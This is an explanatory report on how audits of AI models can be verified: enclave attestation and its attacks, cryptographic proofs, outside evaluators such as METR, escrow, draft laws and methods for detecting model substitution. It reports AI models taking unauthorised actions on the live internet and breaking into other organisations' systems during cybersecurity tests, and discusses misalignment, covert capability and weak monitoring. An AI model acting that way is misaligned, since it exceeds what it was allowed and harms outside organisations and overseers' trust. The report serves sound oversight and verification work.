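In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a machine can extract the keys its enclaves use to sign their reports. With such a key, they could sign a report of a test that never took place. SecurityWeek reports that the attack affects the latest Intel and AMD enclaves and also breaks attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, which depends on those enclaves. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its products aren't meant to stop physical attacks of this type. AMD took the same view and planned no fix, according to The Hacker News (2025), which also reported that there was no evidence anyone had used the attack outside research.

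A year later, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, made a rogue virtual machine on an Intel processor pass attestation as a trusted one. The attacker needs control of the host's software and brief, one-time physical access. Possible attackers include data-centre staff, someone who tampers with the equipment during delivery, and a government that demands access. Intel and AMD again replied that physical attacks fall outside the protection they promise. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that no simple software update can fix the weakness.

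Physical access is a particular problem for AI audits because a large AI company may own the data centre where the test runs. The company has the most to gain from a forged pass, and it could open the machine. The auditor can reduce this risk by running the test on a machine that the company can't physically access.

Moving to a rented machine still leaves some risk. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that let a malicious cloud operator forge the attestation reports of AMD enclaves without touching the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that this time AMD accepted the problem as a vulnerability and issued firmware updates. An auditor can now guard against this attack by refusing reports from outdated firmware, which was not possible before the updates.

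Another weakness is that a report identifies the software running in the enclave but not necessarily the machine at the other end of the user's connection. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden showed that an attacker could divert a connection to a compromised machine after the user had checked a genuine one. They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems include one that Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp. A hospital whose connection was diverted could send patients' questions to a machine that no auditor had checked.

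Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. A forger would then have to break all of them to fake a consistent set of results. But each enclave also receives the weights and the tests, so an attacker who wants to steal that data needs to break only one.

### Choosing between an enclave and a proof

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Up to 94 times the GPU time for FlashProve | About 1% to 20% on GPUs, or up to 40% with unadapted software |
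| What people must trust | Mathematical assumptions and the program that checks the proof | The manufacturers, the firmware, the software image, the signing keys and whoever guards the machine |
| Secrecy of the weights | Hidden from the auditor if the system is fully zero-knowledge | Hidden from the auditor and the machine's operator |
| Secrecy of the tests | The provider sees them | Hidden from the provider |
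| Model tested | Usually an integer version | The served version, if it fits |
| Judges and tools | Need further proofs | Run as ordinary software |

Other cryptographic methods could hide the tests from the provider without an enclave, but they are far slower. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, put them at hundreds of seconds per token. Even at 100 seconds per token, the hospital's 200,000 tokens would take 231 days.

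An enclave can run the served model in its usual number format, but its results may still not exactly match those customers receive. The enclave's protection disables one method of combining results across GPUs, so some software switches to another, which could change the answer to a borderline request. The provider can avoid this by serving customers from the same kind of enclave.

An enclave is better for a secret suite, an agent that uses tools, or a model that changes every week. The auditor can put a fixed copy of the web pages an agent uses inside the enclave, where the provider can't access it.

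A proof is better when the provider controls the hardware, or when the relying party doesn't trust the manufacturer, as might happen between rival governments. It also suits records that must last many years. If someone steals an enclave's signing key, the log's dates show which reports were made before the theft was discovered, but not which were made before it happened. A proof has no such key to steal, though a mathematical breakthrough could undermine it.

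The two methods can also check each other if the provider serves an integer model, which gives the same answer to the same request every time. The enclave would run all 2,000 requests and publish a commitment to each answer as well as the total. The auditor would then pick 50 requests at random, and the provider would prove those answers. If a broken enclave had let the provider forge a tenth of the answers, this check would catch it about 99.5% of the time. It would catch a single forged answer only 2.5% of the time. The auditor would also have to replace the 50 requests afterwards, because the provider would have seen them.

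## Having an outside evaluator run or check the tests

An outside evaluator can run the 2,000 requests herself and sign the result, without a proof or an enclave. She can also judge whether they were the right requests, which neither tool can do. But the hospital has to trust that she is competent and independent of the provider.

### Running, watching and reviewing

The evaluator can run the tests, watch the provider run them, or review evidence that the provider has already collected.

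| Arrangement | What it can establish | Access it needs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | How a model responded to requests she chose | The public interface, or the weights if she wants to be sure which model she is testing | Through the interface, the provider could send her requests to a more cautious model |
| Watching the run | That the provider ran the agreed suite on a particular model and counted correctly | The weights file, the machine and the complete logs | The provider could have run the suite ten times before she arrived |
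| Reviewing evidence | Whether the evidence supports the provider's conclusion | Internal reports, logs and staff | The provider could leave out unfavourable evidence |

An outside evaluator who has the weights can compute their hash and put it in her signed record. If she has the logs, she can check them for abandoned runs. Staff can tell her about decisions that aren't in any log, such as a manager dropping 50 requests because the model kept failing them.

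Rerunning a random sample of the requests is often enough, as with the spot check on an enclave's answers. If the provider recorded 20 harmful answers as refusals and the evaluator reruns 200 of the 2,000 requests at random, she has an 88% chance of including at least one of the 20.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own tests on companies' models. In August 2026 it published an account of a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had deliberately been given internet access and was running without its cybersecurity safeguards. Tests designed by outsiders can find behaviour that a provider's own suite doesn't look for. But because this test was run without those safeguards, customers can't assume that the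 product would act the same way.

A reviewer depends on the records the provider hands over, and the provider may not know that they are incomplete. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which the company noticed only when assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. If METR had reviewed only the first collection, it would have missed the fourth incident even if its reasoning had been sound.

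METR has worked with several kinds of access. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed an argument that Anthropic had written. Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts and other internal material, answered questions in writing and let METR interview staff. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, and METR could build its own case about the risk from AI agents inside the four companies.

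### METR's October 2026 review

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out eight claims, including these:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed.
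- Severe hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely.
- Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appears only in certain situations.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

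Limited capability deserves so much weight because a model that can't carry out a complicated attack unnoticed is less dangerous, even if its aims are bad and the safeguards are weak. Capability is also easier to test than aims. Repeated failure at a hard task is fairly direct evidence that a model lacks the skill, if it is trying. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about a model's aims, because a badly misaligned model could behave well too.

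However, an argument based on limited capability soon becomes outdated. Anthropic acknowledges as limitations of its analysis that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger. A relying party should therefore treat METR's agreement as applying only to the models of July 2026 and ask for a new review when a stronger model arrives.

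The internal report contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an outsider who had read only the public report would probably have overestimated it. METR could tell readers that the withheld evidence was unfavourable, but readers had to take its word for that.

Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's pre-publication check. But a veto makes published reviews harder to interpret, because readers can't tell whether the company has blocked less favourable ones. A provider that publishes only its best test run creates the same problem.

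### Comparing a review with a proved score

Everyone who checks a proof of the 2,000 refusals should get the same result, whereas another expert could read the same internal report and disagree with METR's judgment that the risk is low. But a proved refusal score would not have exposed the weak monitoring, because the 2,000 requests don't test it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much as possible. Outsiders could then judge the evaluator as well as the company, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra concedes that this has limits. When METR investigated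 how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, it described its methods publicly but did not publish its prompts or code.

Commitments could make reviews easier to check. Anthropic could arrange the paragraphs of its internal report in a Merkle tree, and METR could sign the root and the number of paragraphs. Readers could then confirm that each public paragraph came from the version METR had read, and count the paragraphs Anthropic withheld. If Anthropic later released one of those paragraphs, anyone could check that it hadn't been changed.

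### Access inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. The aim, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands.

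METR has the highest of three tiers of access, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
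| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the first tier, is reviewing the report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. If it publishes a favourable review, readers should remember that Anthropic could have refused permission.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November 2026. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Of the four evaluations, this one comes closest to checking whether the hospital's 2,000 requests were the right ones. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It will have access to checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) and monitoring records.

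The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these projects but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and face limits on whom they can talk to, and none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the terms, arguing that they make it easy for the company to hide things.

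Evaluators could describe such differences with the assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. If evaluators stated their level next to their conclusion, the hospital could tell a six-week study from permanent access without reading the contract.

### Payment, publication and control of the tests

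Donations fund METR, but METR says AI companies have also given it access to models and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. A company could withdraw this support after a critical report. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove.

Accenture's position is more awkward. Anthropic named the consulting company as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside Anthropic, and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture could still do honest work, but the hospital couldn't tell whether the business relationship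 had softened a finding.

Payment from a common fund would weaken the financial pressure, but the provider would still have influence if it could choose the evaluator, as Anthropic and OpenAI currently do. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares its arrangement to the one at large banks, where regulators keep permanent inspectors on site. The comparison is imperfect because a bank can't replace its regulator with one it prefers.

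An evaluator also needs some control over the tests. Within the training run that OpenAI and METR have agreed on, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. But METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower. A provider that can keep a subject out of the agreement doesn't need to suppress findings on it. The evaluator's report should therefore list what she asked to test but was not allowed to.

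Information from conversations with staff is especially hard to publish. Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's four evaluators, can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and the logs are unclear, Apollo can't report it. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

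Redactions cause a similar difficulty, because the information a company most wants to protect can also be the most relevant to the risk. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) dealt with this by judging each of the five redactions separately. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can still require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the hidden text.

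METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), drew on a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The deeper access gave METR better evidence, but much of it was too sensitive to publish, so readers can't fully check these conclusions. METR disclosed, in a passage quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted.

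Reviews can still change what a company tells the public. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published its original review with an updated one that covered the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and explained how the two differed, so readers could see the original criticism even if Anthropic later fixed the fault.

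METR has also proposed general terms, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For a suite like the hospital's, an evaluator could meet most of these by publishing her report with a page that states who paid, who chose the tests, which requests for access the provider refused, and how many passages it removed.

### Keeping the tested model in escrow

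A provider that won't release its model today could place a copy in escrow, depositing it with a third party under a promise to release it later. The auditor would publish the hash of the weights when she runs the suite and commit to the complete transcripts. After the release, anyone could confirm that the deposited model matches the published hash, rerun the 2,000 requests and compare the answers with the transcripts.

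The provider and the auditor should agree on the condition for release before the test, or the provider could keep delaying the release. One possible condition is that freely available models have become stronger in every dangerous area the auditor tracks, so that the release adds little risk. That might take years, which is too long for a hospital that wants to use the model now, but the prospect of a later check could still discourage a provider from forging results.

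The deposit has to cover the whole manifest, not just the weights, and even then a few answers could differ on a rerun. Whoever holds the copy would also be a target for thieves. The provider could reduce that risk by encrypting the copy and splitting the key among several organisations, but all of them would then have to still exist on the release date.

### Laws and draft laws

Companies have mostly accepted outside evaluation voluntarily. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House promising to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that promise by having an outsider do a narrow review of the company's own evidence, without running any tests.

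The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, is more specific. Providers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could pose large-scale risks, it calls for rigorous evaluations and qualified independent evaluators. There are exceptions, for instance if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the provider has looked for a suitable evaluator without success. The code therefore covers whether the tests are adequate but does not require cryptographic proof that they took place.

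In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and would let the government block risky training. Evaluators inside a company could watch tests being run and question how staff had chosen them, so they could help check both whether the tests were run as claimed and whether they were adequate. How well this worked would depend on the evaluators' powers and on who appointed them.

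Anthropic had earlier circulated a confidential draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A test score would rarely be enough to show this, even with perfect proof of how the test was run, because the court would also need evidence that the failures could lead to a catastrophe.

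Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, argued that this sets an enormously high bar for government action. The bill would also override some state laws. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts that passing it would be clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law would be lost. Amodei replied to Calvin that Anthropic had supported state safety laws and publicly argued that the government should be able to block releases. He accepted that the company could have handled the draft better. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the wording on state laws.

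### A standard suite as a condition of deployment

Some proposals would forbid deploying a model that hasn't passed an agreed suite. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers such a rule for an agreement between rival governments. Developers would commit every checkpoint to at least one independent governing body without revealing the weights. A model would have to be on a list of approved systems before anyone could use it, even inside the company that made it. Approval could require passing a standard suite, which the parties could update as testing improves.

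The approval would be worth little if a country could test one model and run another, so most of Cankaya's design concerns the models in use:

1. Devices on the data centre's network cables record the traffic and give the verifier signed hashes of it. The operator keeps the data.
2. The verifier later picks some of these hashes at random.
3. The operator puts the matching data into a secure, isolated environment, where the computation runs again.
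4. The environment reports only what both sides agreed to disclose, such as whether the model was on the approved list.

Random sampling can be enough because a cheating government wants to stay hidden. Suppose the verifier checks one computation in 10,000. A government that runs 50,000 forbidden computations has less than a 1% chance of escaping every check, whereas one that runs only 1,000 has about a 90% chance. Cankaya argues that cheating isn't worthwhile if the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. Running the 1,000 computations would therefore not be worthwhile if the loss from being caught were at least eleven times the expected gain.

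A failed check doesn't prove that anyone cheated, since a flipped bit or a software fault could also cause a mismatch. If the verifier treated every fault as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if it excused every fault, cheats could pass off violations as faults. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure than the last, that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

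Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give an example of a rule that such an agreement might contain. Developers would have to test how much a new model increases access to weapons of mass destruction, and fix any unmanageable risk before deploying the model widely. To verify compliance, states would need to confirm four things:

- The developer produced the declared model and its outputs in the way it claims.
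- The test results are genuine.
- Known data centres are not doing undeclared work.
- Nobody has a large hidden data centre.

A proof of the hospital's 2,000 refusals would contribute only to the second of these. A country could prove every test result for its declared model while running a dangerous model elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues suggest six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on hardware, namely security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around these three until the technology improves substantially. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and intelligence work, all of which need less preparation. Whistleblowers could be particularly useful for checking the tests themselves, since an employee may know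 that a colleague leaked the questions, which no sensor would detect.

Neither proposal settles what the suite should contain. Baker and colleagues leave open whether scoring below a given threshold on a test addresses the policy concern. This matters more when a model must pass the suite before anyone may use it, because developers then have a strong reason to train for that suite. Rival governments could each write half of the requests in secret and publish commitments to them before the developer commits to its model. Neither government could then give its own developers the whole suite in advance, though each could still leak its half.

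## Checking that the served model is the tested model

The attestation in the hospital example ties 2,000 refusals to a model with commitment 7be1…, but it doesn't oblige the provider to answer a patient's question with that model tomorrow. The test result is evidence about tomorrow's reply only if the hospital can tie that reply to the same commitment. An enclave that signs each reply would make that link, but most large commercial services don't offer one, so the hospital needs other ways to check.

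When a provider declares an update, the manifest changes and the hospital can see that its attestation has lapsed. In model substitution, the provider serves a different model under the old name. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, give four examples: a smaller model from the same family, a version with rounded weights, a model from another family, and a fine-tuned variant. They also count unintentional substitution, so even an honest provider can be at fault.

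### Motives and evidence

Providers that substitute a different model usually do it to save money. A smaller model needs less computation per reply, and 4-bit weights take up a quarter of the memory of 16-bit ones. Song lists other ways to save: skipping layers, dropping the early part of a long conversation, cutting the reasoning budget, or reusing an old answer to a similar question. At busy times, a provider can also route some requests to a cheaper model instead of making customers wait.

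Most of the measured evidence concerns resellers. Lin, Wan and colleagues tested ten commercial gateways, which sell access to many companies' models through one account, and found that some models were replaced without notice (*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, 2026). In one check, they tracked the number of tokens the service had cached over a 25-turn conversation, which drops when a different model takes over.

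Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers that offer models in countries where the makers don't sell them. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested three of them closely. Of the 24 model offerings they checked, 11 failed a test of the model's identity. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own interface and about 37% through the resellers. Scores for harmful answers ranged from slightly below the official model's to nearly twice as high, so a hospital using a substitute could get more harmful answers as well as less capable ones.

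Zhang and colleagues caution that a difference in behaviour doesn't reveal its cause, and that even a match with another model's fingerprint is not proof. Their figures don't show how often companies substitute models on their own services.

### What the checker needs

| Method | What the checker must hold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof with every reply | The model's commitment | Heavy computation, or tolerances that leave room for cheating |
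| Random challenges after the fact | A receipt for each reply, and often the weights or a key made from them | Rare substitutions can escape |
| Re-execution | The weights, the full request and details of the hardware and software | The checker sees the weights and the users' questions |
| Activation fingerprints | Reference values from the real model | A match covers only part of the computation |
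| Statistical comparison | Access to the interface, and reference answers or the weights | The provider may recognise the tests |

### Comparing outputs through the interface

The hospital can test the served model statistically without the provider's help. Language models asked to pick a random number favour some numbers over others, and the favourites vary between models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask five simple questions of this kind, using 250 requests in total, and compare the spread of answers with that from a service they trust to run the advertised model. An audit costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and in tests with 16 models it detected complete replacement at a high rate. The auditor could record the hospital's reference answers during the attested run. However, a change to the system prompt or the sampling settings can also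 make the test report a different model when the model is the same.

Partial substitution is harder to detect because most replies are genuine. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tackle it in three steps:

1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary requests and runs each reply through her own copy of the advertised model. She scores how improbable the reply is compared with what that model normally writes.
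2. She finds the temperature at which the scores centre on zero. This allows for an honest provider's sampling settings, which tend to shift all the scores together.
3. She counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable. She flags the provider if the count is higher than she would expect from any of 16 to 19 honest configurations. For short replies from one model, Qwen3.8-27B, seven such replies were acceptable and eight were not.

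Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 services that they had classed as honest, and the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When another model wrote a tenth of the replies, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for less than 16 cents in API charges. The audit was worse at detecting the previous release of the same model. In one setting with long replies, it flagged that release at most 7% of the time, even when the older release wrote a quarter of the replies. A provider could easily substitute an older release, which may refuse different requests.

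Services with 4-bit weights also passed the audit on short replies. Detecting such rounding depends on the kind of question asked. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), one kind exposed a 4-bit version of a small model 42% of the time and another only 6% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5%.

Any test through the interface fails if the provider recognises it. Miao and colleagues point out that a reseller could inspect each prompt and send likely tests to the real model. Preventing this requires the provider to commit to how it produced each reply before it knows which replies the auditor will check.

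### Random challenges

In a challenge scheme, the provider returns a receipt with every reply. The receipt is a commitment to a record of the computation. Later the auditor picks some receipts at random, and the provider has to open the records behind them.

Suppose the provider substitutes a fraction *p* of its replies. If the auditor makes *k* independent random challenges, they all miss the substituted replies with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so she finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If *p* is 1% and she wants a 95% chance of finding one, 0.99ᵏ must be at most 0.05. Dividing ln 0.05 by ln 0.99 gives 298.1, so she needs 299 challenges. She would need 29 if the provider substituted 10% of replies, and 2,995 if it substituted 0.1%.

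The total number of replies doesn't appear in the formula, so 299 challenges work as well for a million replies as for ten thousand. But the auditor has to draw from the replies the audit is about. Suppose the hospital receives one in a thousand of the provider's replies, and all of the hospital's replies come from a substitute model. An auditor who spread 299 challenges over all customers would discover this only 26% of the time, while one who challenged a single reply to the hospital would always discover it.

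The formula also assumes that a challenge always exposes a substituted reply. If it does so only with probability *q*, the auditor must replace *p* with *pq*. If *q* is 0.5, the auditor needs 598 challenges instead of 299. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) distinguishes between sampling requests and sampling parts of one request, and notes that a committed record can contain invalid computation outside the checked part.

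A provider that can predict which replies will be challenged can use the attested model for those and a cheaper one for the rest. The auditor would then find nothing wrong, however many replies she checked. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor poses as an ordinary customer, and reveals who she is and asks for a proof only after she has the replies and their commitments. To make this possible, the provider records the scores behind each choice of token, which takes about 1 KB per token. Her requests must still look ordinary, and 299 questions about poisons from one account would stand out. She could instead challenge replies to real patients, but then the hospital may have to let her read their questions.

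The provider might also refuse some challenges. If it substituted 1% of its replies, about three of the 299 challenges would involve substituted ones, and the provider could claim that a disk failure destroyed exactly those records. If the auditor excused up to three missing records, her chance of catching the provider would fall from 95% to about 35%. She should therefore count an unanswered challenge as a failed one. She and the provider also need to agree on how long it must keep its records and how quickly it must answer.

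### CommitLLM

LambdaClass' *CommitLLM* describes a challenge scheme for models with public weights, which LambdaClass developed with the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems. It works as follows:

1. The verifier computes a Merkle root over the weights. She also picks secret random numbers and combines them with the weights to make a short key.
2. The provider runs the model normally and returns a receipt with each reply. The receipt fixes the record of the computation, the settings, the prompt, the randomness used for sampling and the number of tokens.
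3. The verifier names some token positions and layers, and the provider opens the record there.
4. The verifier checks the matrix multiplications with her key and repeats most of the simpler steps on an ordinary processor.

A small example shows how the key works. A weight matrix has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the provider reports that it turned the input (1, 2) into (17, 23). The verifier's secret numbers are 3 and 2, so during setup she computed 3 × (5, 6) + 2 × (7, 8) = (29, 34). She now compares 29 × 1 + 34 × 2 with 3 × 17 + 2 × 23, and both are 97. If the provider had used different weights and reported (17, 24), the second sum would be 99 instead of 97. The provider can't choose errors that cancel out because it doesn't know the secret numbers. With 4,096 rows and columns, she needs about 8,000 multiplications per check instead of nearly 17 million.

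Recording the computation slowed generation by 12% to 14%, not counting the work of finalising the receipt. A routine check of ten layers takes 1.3 milliseconds per token for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The check is only approximate for attention, the step that compares each token with earlier ones, because LambdaClass doesn't expect GPU results there to repeat exactly. In tests on two smaller models, more than 99.8% of the values were within one rounding step of the expected result, and the largest difference was nine steps.

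The hospital's provider keeps its weights secret, so only someone with inside access could make the verifier's key. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an enclave instead. The provider divides the model into blocks of layers, stores the values passed between blocks, and sends the client hashes of those values. The client later chooses a block, and an enclave recomputes it and reports whether the results agree within rounding error. The client never sees the weights, and the enclave needs memory for only one block at a time.

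### Checking a path through the model

The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) checks even less of the computation. It treats the model as layers of artificial neurons, where each neuron calculates one number from the numbers in the previous layer.

1. The client holds a commitment to the correct weights.
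2. For each request, the provider returns the output and a commitment to the trace, the list of every neuron's value.
3. The client sends a random number. This selects one neuron in the output layer, then one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
4. The provider reveals the values along this path, the values that feed into each neuron on it, and the connecting weights.
5. The client recalculates each neuron on the path and accepts the output if all the results match.

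Checking a path of neurons is more useful than checking a few scattered ones because two models may differ noticeably only in their later layers. The path also ends at the input, which the client knows.

Anchuri and colleagues compared the base version of Llama-2-7B with the chat version, which has very similar weights. When they put one model's values through the other's weights, the average mismatch grew from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. With their method, committing to a trace took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM, an earlier zero-knowledge system, took 388.3 seconds to prove a run of the same model. Their proof is larger than zkLLM's, at 3.14 MB against 183 kB, and every challenge reveals some of the weights.

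The security argument covers a provider that runs a different model and commits to that model's real trace. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge traces for Llama-2-7B, and no forgery came close to passing in about 3.5 million path checks. But if a provider falsifies a single neuron in a layer of 4,096, the chosen path has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of including that neuron. By the detection rule, the client would need to check about 12,300 paths to catch this with 95% probability. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem.

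### Re-execution and rounding

An auditor with the weights can also run the model again on the same request and compare the results. But two machines running the same model may give different replies, because they may add numbers in a different order and round after each step. For example, if a machine that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds down each time and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001.

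GPUs split long sums into groups, and the grouping depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests in a batch. Different chips also use different approximations for functions such as exponentials. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two possible next words are almost tied, they can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the reply then continues from that different word.

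In June 2026, Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that most of this apparent randomness is predictable. Repeated runs on unmodified software matched in every bit as long as these conditions stayed the same:

- the type of GPU
- the weights, in the number format in use
- the way the provider divides the model between GPUs
- the software versions
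- the batch size at each step

Different GPUs of the same type gave identical results. The content of the other requests in a batch did not affect a reply, although the number of requests could. The only truly random results came from some integer-weight software, in which parallel processes add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU on an ordinary processor. In a test on the attention step of a model with 4 billion parameters, all 71 million values matched those from a real GPU. An auditor may therefore not need the provider's hardware. The provider can record the conditions of a computation and a hash of one value from late in it, and the auditor can calculate what the hash should be. A mismatch means that the provider's records are wrong, because rounding can't explain the difference. A scheme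 like CommitLLM could in principle require exact agreement on attention too.

Cankaya estimates the computing power needed to recheck 50 batches of 64 replies every day. The arithmetic would occupy about three large server processors, and emulating the GPUs would raise that to thirty or more. If 0.1% of the records are false, there is a 96% chance that the day's 3,200 replies include at least one of them. That figure assumes the replies are independent. If the provider falsified whole batches, the auditor would effectively have a sample of 50, and her chance of detection would be about 5%.

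The emulator doesn't yet cover chips from other manufacturers or mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the leading models. Even with a perfect emulator, the auditor would need the weights and the full text of each request, including the hidden system prompt.

### Activation fingerprints

The auditor can also compare a small fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate values inside it. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, takes the fingerprint from one published layer. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into separate features, produces a short summary for each token. The provider commits to the summaries in a Merkle tree before anyone asks to see them, and the auditor then opens and scores random positions. Committing first prevents the provider from serving users a substitute and running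 the real model only to answer the auditor. Liu reports an overhead of 18.5% for single requests and at most 2.1% for batches of 32, with 224 bytes per request.

A fingerprint is useful only if substitutions change it more than ordinary rounding does. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) measures this with small Llama and Qwen models. It sums the differences in logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token, over three positions.

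| Change | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
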